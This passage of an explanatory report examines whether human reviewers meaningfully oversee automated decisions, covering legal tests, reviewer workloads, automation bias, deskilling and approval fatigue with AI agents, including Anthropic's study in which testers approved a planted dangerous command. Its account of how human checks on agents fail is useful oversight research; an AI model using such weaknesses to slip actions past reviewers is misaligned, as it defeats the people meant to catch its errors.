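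Suppliers can also keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new requirements, until they significantly change its design. A lender that installs loan software in November 2027 may therefore use it for years without the tools for overseers that Article 14 describes. The same amendments clarify that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

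### Newer definitions in Britain and California

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is how regulators had already interpreted the law. Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

At the same time, it made decisions easier to automate. Unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, a British organisation can generally automate it as long as it informs the people affected, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention if they ask for it. This gives lenders less reason to employ a human reviewer in name only, because they have less to lose by admitting that their decisions are automated. Whether applicants benefit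 depends on how many of them ask for a human and what that human does.

California's privacy agency has written the most practical definition of human involvement, in rules on automated decision-making that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision, analyses that output and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who reads only the recommendation fails this test, even if she understands it.

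The state's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, including much of what a lender holds on its applicants. An employer that screens job applicants with software has no such exemption.

The table shows how these tests would treat an employee who signs refusals without reading the files.

| Test | What makes human involvement count | The employee who reads nothing |
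|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | A person takes part | Counts |
| Article 22, as EU regulators read it | Real influence on the outcome, with authority and competence | Doesn't count |
| SCHUFA ruling | The lender doesn't draw strongly on the score | Makes no difference to the score's status |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Depends on what her tools and working conditions allow |
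| United Kingdom | Involvement is meaningful, considering the extent of profiling | Doesn't count |
| California | Reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the result | Doesn't count |

The stricter definitions leave the reviewer's employer little room to argue about the law, but someone still has to show that she reads nothing. Her working conditions are often the best clue.

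### A little over a second per claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, an American health insurer. The system compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. If they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting them in batches of 50.

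Cigna disputed the account. It called PxDx a simple sorting tool that involved no AI, and said the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them. That may be so, but a patient whose insurer refuses a claim can still get the bill. The software's sophistication also matters little here, because a doctor can sign a denial without really reviewing it whether a simple rule or a neural network flagged the claim.

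Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. He ruled only on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, not on whether Cigna had broken its promises to the patients.

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. If Cigna had allowed five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for eight weeks. An individual doctor could not have made up the difference by being more conscientious. The people who decide how many reviewers to employ therefore largely determine what kind of review customers get.

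### How many files fit into a day

The same calculation works for the lender. If the reviewer works an eight-hour day without a break, she has 9.6 minutes for each file when there are 50 a day and just under 58 seconds when there are 500.

In nine and a half minutes, the reviewer might spend one minute reading the recommendation, one checking that the credit record belongs to the right person, four comparing the applicant's stated income with her bank statements, and two reading her letter about the missed payments. That leaves about a minute and a half to decide and write down the reason, with no time to telephone anyone. In 58 seconds, the reviewer could read the recommendation and perhaps check the name.

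Averages can mislead, however, because a reviewer needn't spend the same time on every file. If she spends ten seconds on each of 450 straightforward applications, she uses 75 minutes and has slightly more than eight minutes for each of the other 50. This is sensible if she can tell which 50 need her attention. Usually she relies on the system, which marks files that are uncertain or close to the cut-off. It would not mark a confident mistake, such as a very low score calculated from another woman's debts, so she would spend only ten seconds on that file.

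Disagreeing also tends to take longer than agreeing. Suppose the lender expects 400 files a day, or 72 seconds each. The reviewer can approve a recommendation with one click, but to override it she has to write a justification and get her manager's consent. That takes an extra six minutes, enough time to review five other files. If the lender measures her by how many files she completes, she has a reason to let doubtful refusals stand, even though her job description gives her full authority to reverse them.

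Spatola (2026) makes a similar point about government offices in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. He argues that time pressure, productivity targets and pressure to standardise make it rational for officials to defer to the system, especially when questioning it is more trouble than it seems to be worth. He calls the result "procedural theater". He also criticises American policymakers for asking whether officials can technically intervene but not whether their working day allows it.

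Some reviewers keep up by having AI do the reviewing. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report about contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models, several of whom lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A loan reviewer could likewise paste each file into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The lender's records would then show a plausible written reason for every decision, even though no human had judged any of them.

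### What an override rate can tell

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. The score came from a short interview, and staff could change the result. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they changed it in 0.58% of cases. Researchers suggested the staff lacked time, feared trouble with their superiors, or believed the computer was more objective than they were.

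A low override rate can mean that reviewers aren't checking decisions or that the system is rarely wrong. If a system is wrong in six cases out of a thousand, a perfect reviewer will override it six times. In Poland, neglect is the more likely explanation, because it seems unlikely that a brief questionnaire could sort unemployed people so accurately. The same figure would be harder to interpret for a well-tested credit model.

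A high override rate isn't proof of good review either, because a reviewer might override at random to look busy. To interpret an override rate, the lender needs to know how often the system is wrong. The lender could have an experienced officer assess a few hundred files without seeing the recommendations, then compare her decisions with the system's. If she disagrees with 8% of the recommendations and the regular reviewers override only 0.5%, they are probably missing many of the system's errors.

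### Approving every step an agent takes

AI agents can turn a manageable workload into an impossible one. Suppose the lender replaces its screening software with an agent that processes each application in twelve steps, which include retrieving the credit record, matching it to the applicant, reading bank statements, requesting missing documents and drafting the letter. To be safe, the lender has the agent ask for permission before each step. A reviewer with 50 files now faces 600 requests a day, with 48 seconds for each. She has less time per decision than she did for the 400 recommendations, although she handles an eighth as many applicants.

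Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents are badly suited to this sort of supervision. The person overseeing the agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. As the approval requests keep coming, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, a problem they call "approval fatigue".

An agent produces plans, written reasoning, commands and exchanges with other software across several places, often faster than anyone can read them. To judge one step properly, the reviewer also has to keep in mind what the agent has already done and what it plans to do next. Mitchell and her co-authors note that governance rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

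At one step, the lender's agent displays the prompt "Merge records 4471 and 4478?" with two buttons, one to approve and one to reject. If the records belong to two women with the same name, approving the merge gives our applicant the other woman's debts. The reviewer could discover this by opening both records and comparing the dates of birth, but the prompt shows neither date, and the previous forty merges were fine. Everything that follows, including the score and the refusal letter, will look correct to anyone who starts from the merged record.

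She could instead review the agent's plan before it starts, or the finished file at the end. Either would save time, but the plan wouldn't mention the merge, and the finished file would show the result without any sign that the merge was doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests.

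### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has traditionally asked users for approval before running a command, unless they choose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task.

Most commands are routine and deserve approval, as the company acknowledges, so the 97% alone doesn't show that users are careless. The difference between the two figures is more informative, because the same population of users disagrees quite readily about things they care about and can judge, like the overall approach to their project. Users probably rejected some harmless plans because they didn't like them, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones.

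Anthropic had an outside research firm recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

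These results call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own to lose, and might have been more careful with their own work. On the other hand, the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and real mistakes are often subtler. The exact percentages may not apply to other workplaces, but a loan reviewer is probably less alert on her five-hundredth request of the day than on her fifth.

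A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands will, when faced with two, stop both less than 2% of the time, if her chances are the same for each. Requiring approval for more steps gives her more opportunities to catch an error, but it also adds harmless requests that make her less attentive.

Many users have stopped answering permission requests one by one. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule approving commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

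This isn't necessarily neglect. Another Anthropic study, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. They had moved from being in the loop to on the loop, and may well have supervised the agent better by reading less of its output more closely.

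A programmer can often work this way safely because she sees the result and can undo a bad edit. If a lender worked the same way, its software would refuse applicants unless an employee happened to step in. When no employee did, the refusal would be solely automated under Article 22, and it would lack the review by a qualified person that Anthropic's usage policy requires before such a decision takes effect.

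## Whether reviewers notice the system's errors

Suppose the lender gives its reviewer 50 files a day instead of 400, lets her reverse any refusal without asking her manager, and stops counting how many files she completes. She still has to notice that a recommendation is wrong before she can correct it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that putting a human in the loop relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

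A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she overrides. A lender rarely knows this rate, because it would have to know which outputs were wrong. Experimenters can measure it because they usually plant the errors themselves.

### Following a wrong answer, or a wrong silence

Automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine instead of checking the evidence, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The loan reviewer commits one if she signs a refusal that the system based on another woman's debts. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the lender's software usually warns of mismatched credit records but doesn't this time, the reviewer may not think to compare the dates of birth.

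Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misgraded more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

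These figures somewhat exaggerate the harm from bad advice, since they compare it with good advice, which may have helped the radiologists. The experiment on omission has a better baseline, because it compares the readers' performance with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both ways. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

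### Why a careful reviewer can miss an error

One explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgment towards it. The lender's reviewer reads "refuse" before she opens the bank statements. She may then notice the overdraft in March and miss the second salary, because the overdraft fits the answer she already has. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more often if they saw its decision before forming their own.

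People also defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose may have to work through the whole case again, which is the work the software was meant to save. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped doctors more with detecting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though he notes that nobody has tested the idea directly. In lending, similarly, a reviewer can spot a wrong date of birth more easily than a mistaken judgment that an applicant's income is "unstable".

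A good system's errors are also hard to catch, because people struggle to stay alert for something that almost never happens. If the lender's system is wrong once in 200 files, a reviewer who reads 50 a day will meet one error every four days on average. Mitchell and colleagues write that people who only watch a system lose track of what it is doing and find it hard to switch from quick, automatic judgments to slow analysis in the middle of a task. The reviewer has to make that switch when she reaches the faulty file, without knowing in advance which one it is.

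This makes the mammography results hard to apply to ordinary work. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion in almost every third case has good reason to become suspicious, unlike one who sees a wrong suggestion once a week. Reviewers in ordinary work might therefore catch an even smaller share of errors than the radiologists in the experiment did. But a mistake in the experiment could not have harmed a patient, and people may take more care when it could.

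### Skills that fade with disuse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. One is that human operators practise less as an automated system does more, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues that automating routine cases also leaves doctors with only the hardest ones while their expertise declines. At the lender, a reviewer who sees only borderline applications would have to judge them without the hundreds of simple ones from which loan officers used to learn what a normal file looks like.

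The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

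The researchers compared only the examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points and persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

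These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average, so it would be surprising if they had lost a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was also being used to detect growths. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when the software is off.

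The study can't establish that the software caused the drop, because doctors were not randomly assigned to use it or work without it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change.

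A larger study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, which are statistically indistinguishable. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Some of them did few examinations in the last period, and once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the final rate was about the same as the first. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI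 did not decline, though doctors may improve over that long anyway.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors might recover their skills during a month-long software outage, but a reviewer who checks the system's output while using it every day, as the Polish doctors did, might not. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

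### Can't she see the error, or won't she object?

A reviewer who lets a wrong loan refusal through may have seen nothing unusual in the file, or she may have had doubts but decided the system was probably right. Her catch rate is the same in both cases, but the lender would need to respond differently. Better evidence or training might help a reviewer who missed the error, while one who noticed it may need more confidence or a more tolerant manager.

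Signal detection theory, first developed for problems such as reading radar screens, can separate the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker have applied it to human oversight of AI. The theory requires both the catch rate and the false-override rate, which is the share of the system's right outputs that the reviewer overrides.

The theory assumes that every file gives the reviewer some degree of doubt about the recommendation. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap, and in the standard version both follow bell curves of the same width. The reviewer objects whenever her doubt exceeds a certain threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

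d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0 and smaller percentages give negative numbers. A reviewer who overrides 40% of the wrong outputs and 4% of the right ones has a sensitivity of z(40%) − z(4%), which is about −0.25 − (−1.75), or 1.5. A reviewer who overrode outputs at random would score 0, because she would override the same share of right and wrong ones.

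The second measure is the reviewer's threshold for objecting, usually written c:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-override rate)]

For the same reviewer, the threshold is −½ × (−0.25 − 1.75), or 1.0. A threshold of 0 would lie midway between the two curves. Hers is one standard deviation higher, so she objects only when she has a lot of doubt.

Suppose the lender tests her, under the name of Ana, alongside two colleagues.

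| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-override rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 4% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Carla | 40% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Ben catches almost twice as many errors as Ana because he objects more readily, not because he is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, Ana would catch 40 of the errors and wrongly override 36 good recommendations, while Ben would catch 77 and wrongly override about 200. The lender's choice between them should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Carla catches errors at the same rate as Ana but can hardly tell good recommendations from bad, so encouraging her to speak up would mostly produce more wrong objections.

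If the system is nearly always right, a reviewer can sensibly set a threshold as high as Ana's and require strong evidence before contradicting it. Deference becomes a problem when the system gets worse and the reviewer doesn't lower her threshold.

### Forty heart sounds and a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a system gets worse. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in the early years of supervised practice, and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal. An AI system offered its own classification of each recording, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in testing.

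The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that 90% were right on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and none on the last ten. In the last block, the sound and the display also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was badly wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half first recorded their own judgment and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think for themselves.

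The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the experiment, six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed a change in the system.

The participants overrode many of the AI's wrong answers. They were more accurate than the AI in the last three blocks, and in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 58% of the time. But there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

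Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The participants who recorded a judgment already had their own answer when they saw the AI's, so anchoring on the first answer can't be the whole explanation.

The accuracy of participants' first answers, given without the AI, stayed about the same in all four blocks, so they weren't getting tired or facing harder recordings. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. The AI's answers there matched every wrong first answer and contradicted every right one, so accuracy could fall only if people gave up right answers. In signal detection terms, they could hear the difference well enough but didn't object often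 enough. Their sensitivity in that block can't be calculated, however, because the AI gave no right answers for them to override wrongly.

The participants' confidence and trust help explain this. As the AI deteriorated, participants who judged first became less confident in their own first answers, even though those answers were as good as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard about the 96% accuracy took each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. A loan reviewer whose manager has praised the new software might react in the same way.

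The participants also lowered accuracy in the first block, from the 90% the AI achieved alone to 81%, so they must have overridden some of its correct answers. Given these figures, they wrongly rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught the block's one error.

Schlicker and colleagues point out several limits of their study. More than a third of the participants were students, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants worked in a quiet laboratory on one isolated task, without a patient to examine or a medical history to read. The system deteriorated quickly and always in the same order. The mismatched display also makes it impossible to tell what caused the results in the last block. Real malfunctions may be subtler, and real doctors are more tired and rushed, so the researchers expect oversight in a clinic to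 be even harder. But a doctor with access to the patient's other test results would have more ways to discover that the AI was wrong.

Even participants who correctly overrode the AI often failed to realise that it was breaking down. In a hospital, a doctor who corrects one patient's diagnosis protects that patient, but unless she also notices and reports the fault, the system can go on misdiagnosing others.

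Such faults can go unnoticed on a much larger scale. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The program was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes a test on 38,455 hospital stays in which it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses, who saw one alert at a time, could learn to distrust the alerts, but they had no comparable way to count the cases the program missed.

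### Wrong advice from a language model

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to test how physicians respond to errors from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. About 70% of the physicians in each of the trial's two groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

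Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations in three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points.

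The trial may have shown the effect of ordinary misinformation rather than automation bias, since a doctor who reads a persuasive but false argument in a textbook may also reach the wrong diagnosis. To isolate the effect of automation, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same errors from a human source. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment that made this comparison. Physicians saw identical wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnoses worsened to a similar extent in both cases.

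The trial also doesn't show how the physicians went wrong. Some may have checked the evidence and still found the false argument convincing, which is a failure of judgment rather than vigilance. If so, their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, was too low, and making them more willing to object would have achieved little. But the physicians knew the model could make mistakes, were free to ignore it, and had other resources at hand, so at least some of them probably accepted advice they could have disproved.

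Whether a doctor was misled or inattentive matters to anyone who writes rules for reviewers, even though a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off either way. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but that awareness helps only if the problem is their attitude to machines. If people are just as vulnerable to a confident colleague, a second human reviewer who has read the same flawed recommendation could repeat the mistake. The trial doesn't show whether training works, because it had no untrained group, and these physicians might have done even worse without their 20 hours of training.

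The trial also didn't include physicians who received no advice. Part of the gap between the groups may come from how much the good advice helped, so the gap doesn't show that physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Other research suggests that flawed advice can have this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

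### When reviewers do catch errors

The Pakistani physicians resisted the flawed advice more often than the headline result suggests. Those who received it named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of all cases. Even if they were right in every case with sound advice, they must have been right in about half of the cases with planted errors. Some succeeded because they never consulted the model, but others probably read the bad advice and rejected it.

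In everyday practice, doctors have been better at noticing the errors of one older kind of automation. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity often print a suggested diagnosis with the tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of tracings that the machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, so they must have caught it in roughly three-quarters. In about 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

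The clinicians caught a much larger share of errors than the radiologists did, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The clinicians had some advantages that a loan reviewer often lacks. The tracing was on the same page as the machine's diagnosis, reading it is a standard part of medical training, and a doctor could check the label against the patient's pulse. The loan reviewer would have a similar chance only if the lender showed her the bank statements and the credit record next to the recommendation and she knew how to read them.

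## Whether reviewers' corrections improve decisions

The share of an AI's errors that reviewers catch doesn't alone show whether they improve decisions, because reviewers also add errors when they overturn correct answers. The clinicians who caught about three-quarters of the wrong heart-rhythm labels may have rejected some correct ones too, but the study included only wrong labels, so it couldn't measure this. In the heart-sound experiment, participants rejected at least a tenth of the AI's correct answers while the system was still working well.

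### Errors removed and errors added

Assume that every loan file has one right answer, approve or refuse, and that the reviewer either lets the system's recommendation stand or reverses it. Let e be the system's error rate, h the reviewer's catch rate and f her false-override rate. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The part e(1 − h) consists of system errors that she misses, and the part (1 − e)f consists of right recommendations that she overturns. Without her, the error rate would simply be e. She improves on the system only if the errors she catches, eh, outnumber the errors she creates, (1 − e)f. That is the case when:

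e > f / (h + f)

Ana, the lender's cautious reviewer, catches 40% of wrong recommendations and overturns 4% of right ones. If she reviews 1,000 files and the system is wrong in 50 of them (5%), she catches 20 errors and misses 30. She also overturns 38 of the 950 right recommendations, so the lender ends up with 68 errors instead of 50. If the system is wrong in 200 files (20%), she catches 80 errors and overturns 32 of the 800 right recommendations, so the total falls from 200 to 152. Her review reduces errors only when the system is wrong in more than about 9% of files (0.04 / 0.44).

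Her colleagues Ben, who objects readily, and Carla, who can hardly tell good recommendations from bad, improve decisions only when the system is much worse.

| Reviewer | Break-even error rate | Errors left when the system makes 50 | Errors left when the system makes 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (h = 40%, f = 4%) | 9% | 68 | 152 |
| Ben (h = 77%, f = 23%) | 23% | 230 | 230 |
| Carla (h = 40%, f = 30%) | 43% | 315 | 360 |

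Ben leaves 230 errors in both cases because he gets 23% of files wrong whether or not the system was right about them. A lender that measured only catch rates would still prefer him to Ana.

A lender that doesn't know its system's error rate can apply the same test by estimating the share of overrides that are right, using a blind second review of some overridden files. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors if and only if that share is more than half. When the system is wrong in 5% of files, only 20 of Ana's 58 overrides are right, so her review adds errors. When it is wrong in 20% of files, 80 of her 112 overrides are right, so her review reduces them.

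### Better systems leave less to correct

A reviewer whose habits stay the same becomes less useful as the system improves, and eventually harmful. If the system is wrong in only 1% of files, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors must overturn fewer than about one in 250 correct recommendations to improve decisions overall, and Ana overturns one in 25.

Ana could become more reluctant to object. In the signal detection model, if she chose the threshold that minimises total errors, her sensitivity of 1.5 would let her reduce the 50 errors to between 47 and 48. If the system were wrong in 1% of files, her best threshold would be so high that she would catch about one of the 100 errors in every 10,000 files. Even if she read every page of every application, her records would look almost the same as those of an employee who read nothing.

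Reviewers may also work less carefully with a better system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who worked with AI of differing quality. Those with low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. If loan reviewers behave similarly, upgrading the system could lower both its error rate and the share of errors they catch.

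### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose all 1,000 of Ana's files carry a recommendation to refuse, 50 of them wrongly. She approves 20 applicants who would repay and 38 who won't. This raises the number of errors but may still be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a bad loan. The lender and the applicant would probably disagree about that ratio, since the lender loses money on bad loans while refusals harm the applicant.

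Counting errors also assumes that the system and the reviewer are answering the same question. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received predictions of reoffending to help them sentence people for serious crimes. The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. An earlier version of the paper reported that they were consistently lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. An error count treats a lenient sentence as a mistake whenever the young person reoffends. A judge who thinks that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would disagree, even if she accepted the prediction.

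A reviewer's catch rate also omits the errors she deters, because they never reach her. An applicant may be less inclined to upload a forged payslip if an employee might call the employer, and the manager may choose a cut-off more carefully if somebody will see whom it excludes. But a developer who counts on a reviewer to catch mistakes may test less, which would raise e.

Reviewers who catch an AI's error don't always correct it, because many decisions have more than two possible answers. A doctor who rightly rejects the AI's diagnosis can replace it with another wrong one.

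### People, AI and both together

The best way to find out whether real reviewers fall above or below their break-even point is to compare the AI alone, people alone and the two together on the same task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons of people working with AI, people alone and AI alone, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a loan reviewer does. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

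The average combines cases where the AI was better than people and adding a person made its performance worse (g = −0.54) with cases where people were better than the AI and the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

The analysis describes one research team that used the same set-up for different tasks. When participants had to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they had to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so it can't explain why people improved on the AI's accuracy on only one. To get from 73% to 90%, the participants classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know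 better when to trust their own judgment.

That would explain why a person's unaided skill matters so much. A reviewer who overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it is only as accurate as she would be without it. To be more accurate than either alone, she has to choose which of its decisions to override, and someone who is poor at spotting fake reviews has little basis for choosing.

These experiments mostly predate today's AI. An update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts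 of the task, though this is only a correlation.

AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain mistakes. Comparing a combination against the better of its two members also poses a problem, because experimenters learn which one is better from the results, whereas a lender has to choose in advance. When the two perform similarly, some of the "better" one's apparent advantage will be luck.

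### Reviewers who never learn the answer

Another objection is that the experiments gave people no chance to become good reviewers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers gave any participants the right answers afterwards.

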